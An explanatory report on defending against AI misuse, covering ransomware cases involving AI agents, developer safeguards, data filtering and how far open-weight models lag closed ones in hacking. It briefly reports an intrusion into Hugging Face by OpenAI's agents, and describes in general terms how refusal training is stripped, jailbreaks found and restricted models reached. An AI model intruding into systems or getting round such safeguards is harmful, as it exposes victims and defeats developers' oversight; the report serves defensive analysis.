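# Defending against AI misuse when developers' safeguards are not enough

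## Model safeguards and societal defences: the basic ideas

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A fraudster may have a chatbot write convincing emails in a bank's name, and an extortion gang may have one write code that locks a company's files. The companies that build these systems try to prevent misuse by changing the system or controlling who may use it. Other measures work outside the AI system. Hospitals keep backup copies of their files, software makers fix security flaws, and DNA manufacturers check their customers. These outside measures matter more once anyone can download a comparable AI system and run it without the developer's involvement.

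The argument for such defences concerns people who misuse AI. An AI system that acts against its makers is a different problem, which researchers call loss of control. The two can look similar when an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself, issuing commands and reacting to the results) does nearly all the work of an attack, but it is still misuse if a person sent the agent to extort money.

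### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI system is built around a model, a program that takes an input such as a question and produces an output such as text or computer code. The model's abilities depend largely on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it and alter it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a range of ways to release a model, from keeping it entirely in-house to publishing the weights, training data and code. For misuse, the most important distinction is between closed and open-weight models. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service or through hosts that the developer approves, whereas anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. (People often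 call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training data and code.) Publishing weights is irreversible. A hosting site can stop many casual users by taking a model down, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already saved.

A developer safeguard is any measure that a developer applies to its model or to access to it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the models' outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and vet customers who want the most sensitive functions. Most of these measures work only while requests pass through the developer's service. A downloaded model still has its refusal training, but the new owner can remove it with a little further training, often at low cost.

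A societal defence is a measure outside the model that reduces the harm from misuse wherever the model runs. For example, a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a closed model, an open-weight model or a person wrote it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls building such defences "adaptation", and defines it as reducing the expected harm while taking as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread. The paper sorts the measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

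Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many actors. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's ability from using a model. It is always relative to a baseline, usually what the same person could do with an ordinary internet search, so a model that recites a recipe from a textbook may sound alarming but provide no uplift. Researchers measure uplift by giving the same task to people with and without the model.

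### The chain of a misuse attack

An attack has to get through several stages before it does lasting damage. The attacker needs the intent to cause harm, the knowledge of how to do it, and the necessary physical materials or access, and must then execute the attack. The damage may spread beyond the first victim, and its final severity depends on how quickly the victims recover. Defenders can prevent an attack by stopping it at an early stage, and can still limit the harm by intervening later.

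Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them, and the attacker demands payment for the key. In February 2026, a ransomware attack closed all 35 clinics of the University of Mississippi Medical Center (Lyngaas, 2026, *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*). The centre cancelled elective procedures, and its doctors worked with pen and paper. The table shows a ransomware attack from start to finish, assuming the gang uses a closed model. An "exploit" is working code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants.

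| Link | What happens | What the model's developer can do | What only others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A gang decides that a hospital is worth extorting | Almost nothing: a ban removes a tool and leaves the motive | Police raise the risk to the gang; refusing to pay lowers the reward |
| Knowledge | The gang learns which flaws to use and prepares its code | Train the model to refuse, filter its outputs, close suspicious accounts | Little, where the knowledge is already public |
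| Access | The gang gets in through a stolen password, an unrepaired flaw or a supplier's software | Block requests for the deceptive email or the exploit | Software makers repair flaws; the hospital installs the repairs and demands more than a password |
| Execution | The gang moves through the network, copies records and encrypts files | Cut the gang off, if it is running the model during the attack | The hospital divides its network into sealed parts and watches for intruders |
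| Spread of damage | Other hospitals lose their systems; patients lose appointments | Nothing | Authorities disconnect hospitals; staff switch to paper |
| Recovery | The hospital rebuilds its systems | Nothing | The hospital restores its files from copies the gang could not reach |

If the gang is running an open-weight model on its own computers, the third column is close to empty all the way down.

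The defences in the lower rows can decide how an attack ends. In February 2024 attackers broke into a Romanian medical software company and got into hospitals through a program they used for everything from admissions to payroll. *No screens, no systems*, a Business Today article relaying a BBC account, reports that the head of the national cybersecurity centre had more than 100 hospitals disconnected from the internet before the attackers could get further. Investigators found the ransomware in 26 of them. The attackers demanded €160,000, and the authorities refused to pay. Most of the hospitals had fairly recent backups and were working close to normally within five days. Nobody reported deaths or serious harm to patients, though some data was permanently lost and staff spent weeks typing paper records back in. The account mentions no AI, but the disconnection and backups would have been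 just as useful if an AI model had written all of the attackers' code.

Attackers now use AI, mostly in the middle of the chain. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026) describes an attack on a group of UK schools in September 2026 that ended with 37 encrypted machines. Researchers at the security firm Bitdefender inferred from the timing of the commands that a person chose each step and a model handled the retries. When a command failed, a corrected version arrived within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the correction was trivial or a complete rewrite, while the move to a new task took minutes. This evidence is indirect, but a similar split turned up on a server that a partner of the Rhysida ransomware group had left exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* describes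 AI coding agents doing reconnaissance and building tools there while people kept control of the targets. The same attacker went after victims' backups before encrypting anything, which is why the last row of the table specifies copies that the gang can't reach.

In one case the AI seems to have gone further. Researchers at the security company Sysdig described an extortion operation in July 2026 in which an AI agent broke into one server, moved to a second and destroyed a database there. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agent relied on ordinary weaknesses in the second server, a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that the owner had never changed. Sysdig's researchers point out that agents can try every old flaw against every exposed machine at almost no cost, which puts neglected systems at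 greater risk. The owner of such a machine can fix these weaknesses, but the model's developer cannot.

### The argument in premises

The case for societal defences comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Developer safeguards bind only models that are still under the developer's control.
2. Capabilities spread. What only one closed model can do today, models outside its developer's control will be able to do later.
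3. Some of the people who obtain such models will use them to attack others.
4. So, from then on, how much harm follows depends on defences outside the model.

**Premise 1** is nearly true by definition for filters, account monitoring and vetting. It is less obviously true of safeguards built in during training, because those are part of the weights. The most promising of these is removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues, in the safety report, cite research in which this withstood hostile retraining ten times better than safeguards added afterwards, possibly at some expense to legitimate uses. If such methods became dependable, the premise would need an exception, but for now Bengio and colleagues consider their effectiveness against real attackers uncertain. The premise also overstates how well safeguards work on closed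 models, because users regularly find wordings that get past them.

**Premise 2** rests partly on falling costs. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on another estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Nobody worries much about GPT-3 now, but any fixed level of ability, including a dangerous one, should likewise become cheaper and more widespread. Capabilities also spread when developers publish model weights, and might spread through theft. The safety report says there were no known, publicly confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, although Meta's Llama model leaked online in 2023, a week after the company began sharing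 it with researchers.

The premise leaves open how long everyone else will take to catch up with the first developer. If it takes a long time, defenders can use that time to prepare (the policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an adaptation buffer). If it takes a few months, hospitals that need years to replace old equipment will not be ready in time.

**Premise 3** is clearly true of crime, given the attacks on the schools and on the servers that Sysdig studied. It is harder to establish how much worse AI makes things. Ransomware attacks were already common. The research firm Comparitech logged 134 confirmed attacks on US healthcare providers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026), but that count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. In early 2026, security researchers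 at IBM found malicious code, probably written by an AI model, in a real ransomware attack. In IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, they call the code "relatively unspectacular" and see the time saved as the main gain from using AI. They could not tell which model had produced it, and investigators who cannot identify the model do not know which developer to ask to trace and ban the attackers. The premise is much less certain for biological weapons, because few people want to make one and the practical obstacles are greater.

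**The conclusion** does not guarantee that outside defences will be good enough. Someone who accepts all three premises but thinks those defences are hopeless has a reason to slow the spread of dangerous models instead, and much of the policy dispute is over this choice. Developer safeguards are still useful, because they stop people who lack the skill or patience to get round them, and they cover the newest and most capable models until someone else has an equivalent.

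Another argument for outside defences, which does not depend on diffusion, is that much dangerous knowledge is also useful. A model that refuses every question about viruses frustrates medical students as well as would-be attackers, and a model that can find software flaws can also help repair them. Defences nearer the victim can be more selective, because they target the harmful use without restricting the capability.

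In a follow-up essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi compares the approach to road safety, noting that deaths began to fall from around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Seat belts and crumple zones were changes to the car, so the record supports combining safer products with a better-prepared society, not relying on preparedness instead of safer products. Road accidents are also not deliberate, whereas a ransomware gang studies the defence and looks for a way round it, as the Rhysida partner did with backups. Bernardi concedes that AI is spreading faster and more widely than earlier technologies.

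### Where the idea stands in official work

Two international documents from 2026 treat societal defences as a separate topic, which they call resilience. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, was published in February with a panel of advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines resilience as a society's ability to resist a shock, keep working while it lasts, repair the damage and adapt so that the next one does less harm. Its examples for cyberattacks are familiar security measures: a second proof of identity at login, networks split into sections, backups kept offline, and incident reports that help others learn.

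The paper's examples come from threats that did not involve AI, and it reports little concrete evidence on how well most of the measures work against threats that do. Funding is also short. Developers bear only part of the cost when their models cause harm, so they have limited reason to pay for defences outside their own models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. More money may follow, since the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes resilience.

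The second document came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revise an agenda that a year earlier had three parts: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems in use. They add societal resilience as a "distinct fourth pillar" because they think the growing number of incidents of misuse and malfunction has shown that prevention alone is insufficient. They put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and say that nobody can rely on prevention alone once a model's weights are public. They also report that scientists broadly expect the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from the developer Anthropic, to spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months. Their research priorities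 include AI tools that favour defenders, faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure, and worldwide screening of DNA orders.

The contributors agreed on what to study but did not settle which items should come first, and they left policy research out of scope. They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so part of the problem is getting people to use the defences they already have.

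## What developer safeguards do and where they stop working

The developer of a closed model usually combines several safeguards, because attackers can get past any single one. The safeguards differ in what an attacker needs to bypass them and in whether they still work after the model's weights are published.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | What it costs an attacker | After the weights are public |
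|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | What the model knows | Obtaining the missing material and training the model on it | Still present, but further training can undo it |
| Refusal training | Which requests the model will answer | Finding a wording that works | Still present, but cheap to remove |
| Input and output classifiers | Requests on the way in, answers on the way out | Finding a wording that also gets past the classifiers | Gone: whoever runs the model can leave them out |
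| Account monitoring and bans | A user's behaviour over time | Lost time, and a new account after each ban | Gone |
| Vetted access | Who may use the riskiest functions | Passing as a legitimate organisation, or taking over its account | Gone |
| Withdrawal | Everyone's access to the model | Switching to another model | Impossible: the copies remain |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might combine most of these safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, checks each request, and another checks the request and the answer together. Both block what they catch and log the incident. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the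 worst cases staff report the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. The developer also pays people to report jailbreaks (techniques for getting past the safeguards) and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered ones.

Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that people have found cheap jailbreaks even for models with classifiers. But finding a jailbreak for a closed model takes time and may get the attacker's account banned, and the jailbreak can stop working the next day.

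None of that applies to a downloaded model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), confirms that refusal training is often easy to reverse. For some open-weight models, reversing it is hardly necessary. When AISI tested the hacking skills of two recent ones, their safeguards barely interfered. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the built-in safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed it to help develop exploits.

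### Estimating the risk that remains

It is hard to say how much protection a closed model's safeguards provide if they can all be broken. Clymer and colleagues propose answering this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their hypothetical developer wants to know whether its safeguards would deter novices from attempting to cause large-scale harm. They define novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards such harm.

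The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. It pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get the model to fulfil a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many each person succeeds with for a given amount of time spent on evasion. Banning the testers would keep interrupting their work, so the developer instead adds a time penalty whenever a real user would have lost an account. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks.

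Next, the developer converts effort into risk:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per successful attempt × average chance that an attempt succeeds*

The chance of success depends on how long people keep trying, and experts have to estimate both that relationship and how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Let *Q* be the number of requests a person would make per day if there were no safeguards, *E(r)* the total time spent evading safeguards in order to get *r* answers, and *p* the chance of success after a given time. Then:

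*p*(with safeguards, after *r/Q + E(r)* days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r/Q* days)

Suppose a plan needs 200 answers and an unprotected model would supply ten a day, so a person would have them all after 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, that person reaches the same chance of success only on day 60. If nearly everyone gives up within a month, the safeguards have removed most of the risk, even though a patient attacker could get past them. The developer then calculates the uplift by taking the remaining risk and subtracting the risk that would exist if it had never released the model.

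This calculation describes the safeguards on the day of the test, but they may become less effective later. Far more people try to break a model after release than before it, and one of them may publish a universal jailbreak, which works on practically any request. Clymer and colleagues simulate this, and in their example the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices need time to make use of the jailbreak. A developer that repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore act in time.

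The one-month deadline is a placeholder, and Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also assume that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. More importantly, the approach suits only slow harms. They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to do serious damage. A developer has time to respond if a novice needs months in a laboratory, but may not if someone needs only one request to produce a convincing fraudulent email.

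The argument also depends on the weights staying private, because one of its claims is that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights makes that claim false. The delay *E(r)* then shrinks towards zero, and a promise to respond within a month means little because the developer can't change copies that others have downloaded.

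The remaining terms in the formula are the number of attempts, the damage each success does, and the chance of success for someone with an unprotected model. Clymer and colleagues leave societal defences out of their safety case, but say such defences would enter it by reducing either the damage from a successful attempt or the chance of success. Their example is hardening critical infrastructure, including by using AI to find and fix flaws quickly.

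The choice of baseline could also mislead. Once criminals can download a comparable open-weight model, the risk is already higher without the closed model, so the closed model adds less. Its developer could truthfully report a small uplift while the total risk was growing.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering is the most durable safeguard for open-weight models so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on biology. They searched the training text for suspect terms, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The stricter version removed 8 to 9% of all documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch and tested them on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

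The filtered models did much worse on these questions and no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

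A tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training may still offer little protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing data filtering would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The harmless research dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests, and a dataset of truly dangerous material could be harder to put together. They also say that nobody knows how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well it would work.

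Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation, and developers typically publish the weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left the rest of their performance largely unchanged. Both the effect and the cost of reversing it grew with model size. But even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, anyone who had the excluded sequences could restore the lost performance with about $80 of computing, so filtering is a modest obstacle for these models at least.

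Stronger forms of data filtering may do better. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents. This measures how much the model failed to learn, and is only weak evidence of how hard it would be to teach it afterwards. Their result on later teaching is more modest, with token filtering ten times more robust than a leading method of making a trained model "unlearn" a subject.

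*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge while the model learned everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one that had only been through filtering. That is a large improvement, but the model had just 1 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion. Filtering seems to work better on larger models, but none of these studies tested a model close to that size.

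### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, such as particular scientific facts. It seems to fail for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Much of the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is precise in this way, and a model can lack detailed knowledge of virology and still write essays, translate and do arithmetic.

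Filtering training data works less well against hacking. Finding a security flaw involves reading code and working out how it could go wrong, which programmers also do when they fix ordinary bugs. A developer could delete hacking manuals from the training data, but removing the underlying skill would probably also remove much of the model's programming ability, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

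A model's hacking ability can also grow faster than its developer expects, as Z.ai says happened with GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made every improvement in post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Z.ai writes that scores on tests of exploit-writing more than doubled. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them.

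Filtering the original training text would not have stopped the model from gaining hacking skill through practice. Z.ai could have left out the security exercises, but practice at ordinary programming might have produced some of the same ability. This suggests that filtering, which works for virology, may not work for hacking, though the evidence is indirect because none of the filtering experiments above tried to remove hacking skill.

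### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it assessed the risks and strengthened the safeguards. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that a small group of partners got access first, and that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. The company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying open weights.

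The weights came out on schedule or slightly early, on 25 August according to noze's *GLM-5.3* or 28 August according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). From then on, the screening, monitoring and user verification applied only to people who chose to use Z.ai's own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai said it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

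GLM-5.3's open weights include its refusal training, but that training seems to offer little protection. Anthropic's researchers report that they could weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic is a competitor with a commercial interest in this finding, but AISI reached the same general conclusion about refusal training in open-weight models.

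So the delay was a safeguard for about two weeks. During that time, Z.ai's partners could look for flaws with a tool that most attackers didn't yet have, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how quickly software makers can fix the flaws and users install the fixes. Z.ai could have chosen a longer delay, but attackers would still have gained access to the model eventually unless Z.ai decided to keep the weights private.

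### The cost to defenders

Safeguards also hinder people with legitimate requests. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this the misuse–use trade-off. They prefer to limit the harm or respond to it afterwards where that is enough, but would restrict capabilities when the possible damage is severe, the alternatives are weak or the restriction can be narrow.

Security work is a difficult case for safeguards because defenders often need to do what attackers do. They write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious, and they take malicious code apart to learn what it did. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, had this problem in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion into its systems by OpenAI's agents. Axios reports that safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

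Vetted access is supposed to solve this problem. The Standard reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has checked. Legitimate security teams can work without refusals, while the public gets a more restricted model. Developers could also limit what the public model knows. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines a chosen subject to one part of the model during training. The developer can then give trusted users the full model and delete that part from the version for everyone else, so both versions come from one training run. Tests so far have used harmless subjects, such as Spanish, in place of dangerous ones, and simpler models than those now in use.

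Vetted access leaves out some defenders who need it. Large companies can get approved more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software, and an organisation in the middle of an intrusion can't wait for its application to be processed. Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. That was partly marketing, and the same release gave the tools to attackers. But the objection to vetted access becomes stronger as open-weight models improve, because an attacker running one privately never sees a refusal, while a defender who relies on a closed model still does unless its developer has approved them.

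## How quickly dangerous capabilities spread beyond their first developer

A closed model's safeguards can prevent misuse of a capability only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. In hacking, the best open-weight models of 2026 were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models lag because new capabilities are expensive to develop, but the cost of reproducing them falls quickly, which lets these models catch up.

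### Why old capabilities get cheaper

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the falling cost of this work to two trends. Chips perform more calculations for each dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result. In symbols:

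*p = A(H(i))*

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *H* converts that money into a number of calculations, and *A* converts the calculations into the finished model's performance. Because both *H* and *A* improve over time, reaching a given performance takes less money each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

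Training a program to label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The number of calculations AI chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the number of calculations needed about every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a fixed result roughly every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold in four years, which is slightly less than the actual fall. Language model costs may fall at a different rate, but they have also been falling.

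Leading developers benefit from the same improvements. In the scenario that Pilz and colleagues describe, the company with the largest budget reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it once the price has fallen far enough, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the largest company has a much better model, and has probably increased its spending as well. The best models keep getting more expensive. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as for GPT-3 three years earlier. Leading companies also publish less about their algorithms than they used to, which slows everyone else down.

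For misuse, the second trend matters more. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates policies with a frontier target, which concern whichever models are the most advanced at the time, from policies with a fixed-capability target, such as preventing novices from hacking a power grid. A government can keep track of the few companies able to build a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, but a fixed capability is much harder to contain because the number of people who can reproduce it keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

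A company's lead can also disappear. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program adds little. Writing a plausible fraudulent email may already be close to such a ceiling. If so, a fraudster loses little by using last year's model, and a bank can't count on a newer model for an advantage.

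### How a capability reaches other people

As training costs fall, rival developers can train similar models. If one of them publishes its model's weights, everyone else pays only to run the model, which can be cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lower prices let an attacker make more attempts, although V4-Pro was also the least successful of these models.

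A developer can catch up faster by imitating a stronger model. In distillation, it collects many answers from that model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The imitator needs only access to the service, so the stronger model's weights can stay private. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more attempts to misuse AI, including by groups trying to distil its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This is a company's account of its own rivals, and the number of attempts is weak evidence of how much ability the imitators gained.

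Stealing a model's weights would spread its capabilities even faster. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try. Some users have already got unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, through a supplier's systems. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating how this happened (The Week's *AI arms race*). Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can still cut off access.

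Finally, people can get more out of a model they already have by giving it better tools and instructions or training it further. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and announced it 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Outsiders with enough skill and computing power could attempt something similar with any published weights. Toner lists this as one way defenders could run out of time, because a new technique might suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking.

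### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee that attackers will soon have a particular capability, and ends when the capability is widely available. Defenders can use this time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar "critical period", but theirs begins when a developer discovers the capability.

The buffer can be longer or shorter than the frontier lag. Suppose forecasters predict in October that a capability is coming, a closed model reaches it the following April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The frontier lag is five months and the buffer is eleven. If instead nobody foresees the capability or notices it in the closed model until July, the lag is still five months but defenders have only two. This can happen because developers don't always find everything their models can do before releasing them.

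Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping weights private for longer, which postpones its end. Toner supports this even though she opposes trying to stop the spread indefinitely. Developers can also help the buffer start earlier with better forecasts and tests, such as Toner's example of uplift trials for biological weapons. She thinks the buffer for novices making known pathogens has already begun, because OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving such people meaningful help.

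Public statements by developers can also provide some warning. In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected his company to have an openly available rival to Anthropic's Fable model by the end of the year. A software maker that took him seriously had months to prepare. But it couldn't learn from such a forecast which flaws the model would find or how reliably it would exploit them, so the forecast was more useful for deciding whether to hire engineers than for deciding what they should fix.

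It is hard to say when the buffer ends, because downloading a model doesn't make someone good at using it. One security researcher told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs seen in real attacks were not very good, and that attackers' skill lagged behind their ambitions. This may give defenders some extra time, but it is less reassuring where criminals put that skill into tools others can use. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers who used to buy malicious chatbots and stolen access keys from other criminals could now use GLM-5.2 to build their own versions.

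### Measurements of the lag

Most of the recent estimates come from AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI. Epoch AI is a research organisation that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into an index of general ability. It also has a separate index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses the hacking index to place GLM-5.3.

| Open-weight model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind | Source |
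|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Hacking tests | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | The same 70 tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 | CAISI |
| Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
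| GLM-5.3 | Several hacking benchmarks | About 4 | CAISI, as Kumari reports |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 | Barry |

AISI's 70 tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, taking programs apart and breaking encryption. They are graded by the human experience they normally require: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight need an expert with more than that. Each model gets five attempts at a task. AISI then looks for earlier closed models with a similar success rate and counts the months between the releases. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. It matched them at all four levels of difficulty, so strong results on easy tasks weren't offsetting failures on hard ones.

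The simulated networks test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was released seven months before it and wasn't the best of its time. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes the leading open-weight model, and others can be further behind. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

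CAISI scores models on a single scale using tasks from several benchmarks. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which tasks the models solve and fail, so it can compare models even if they were not all tested on every task. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, the higher-scoring one should succeed about ten times for every failure, or 91% of the time. CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. In general ability, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

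Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes tested the model together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is built on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is given a known flaw and must turn it into an exploit, with milestones ranging from a simple crash to running code of its choice on the target.

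Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. They also managed to run their own code by exploiting an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The institutes did not give a lag in months, and their overall score for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

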